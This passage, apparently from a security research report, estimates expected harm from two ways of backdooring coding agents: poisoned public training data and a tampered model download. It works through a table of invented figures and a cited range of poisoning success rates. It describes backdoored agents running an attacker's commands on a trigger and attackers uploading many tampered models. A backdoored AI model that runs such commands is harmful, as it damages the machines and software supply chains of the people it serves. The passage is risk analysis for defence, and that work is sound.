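The chain for expected harm can compare a backdoor with wide reach and a low success rate to one with narrow reach and a high success rate. In both cases here, coding agents run an attacker's command, and each command run counts as one unit of harm. The chain leaves out the probability that the backdoor gets in place and how long it stays there, so the comparison needs both as additional factors. All the numbers are invented.

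| | Poisoned public data | Tampered download |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100,000 | 50 |
| Trigger encounters per deployment each month | 2 | 20 |
| ASR for a single attempt | 0.5% | 80% |
| Share that takes effect unchecked | 10% | 25% |
| **Harmful commands a month** | **100** | **200** |
| Months in use | 18 | 1 |
| **Harmful commands in total** | **1,800** | **200** |
| Chance that the attacker gets this far | 5% | 50% |
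| **Expected harmful commands** | **90** | **100** |

The first case has 2,000 times as many deployments as the second but does less harm each month. The second has 160 times the success rate, ten times as many trigger encounters and 2.5 times the share that goes unchecked, which multiply to a factor of 4,000.

The final figures are so close that a small change in one assumption can reverse their order. If the success rate for the poisoned data were 1% instead of 0.5%, its expected total would be 180, well above that of the tampered download. If the tampered model stayed in use for six months instead of one, its total would be 600. One month seems reasonable for a template that anyone can read, but a backdoor in the weights might last much longer.

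Of the measured numbers in the table, the success rate of poisoned public data is the most uncertain. In Hu and colleagues' largest agents, it ranged from 0.07% to 50.9%, depending on the trigger and the amount of poison. If the other numbers stay the same, that range gives between 14 and about 10,200 harmful commands a month.

Nobody has measured the chance that the attacker gets this far, and it matters just as much. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the expected total for poisoned public data drops to 18. An attacker who tampers with downloads can also improve their chances by uploading many models, and each extra upload takes little effort.

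Harm per command may differ too. If one of the 50 companies publishes software that millions of people install, a single command on the right machine there could do more damage than all the others combined. The expected totals also don't show how widely the outcomes vary. With these numbers, poisoning public data has a 5% chance of producing 1,800 harmful commands and a 95% chance of producing none, while the tampered download has a 50% chance of producing 200 and a 50% chance of producing none.
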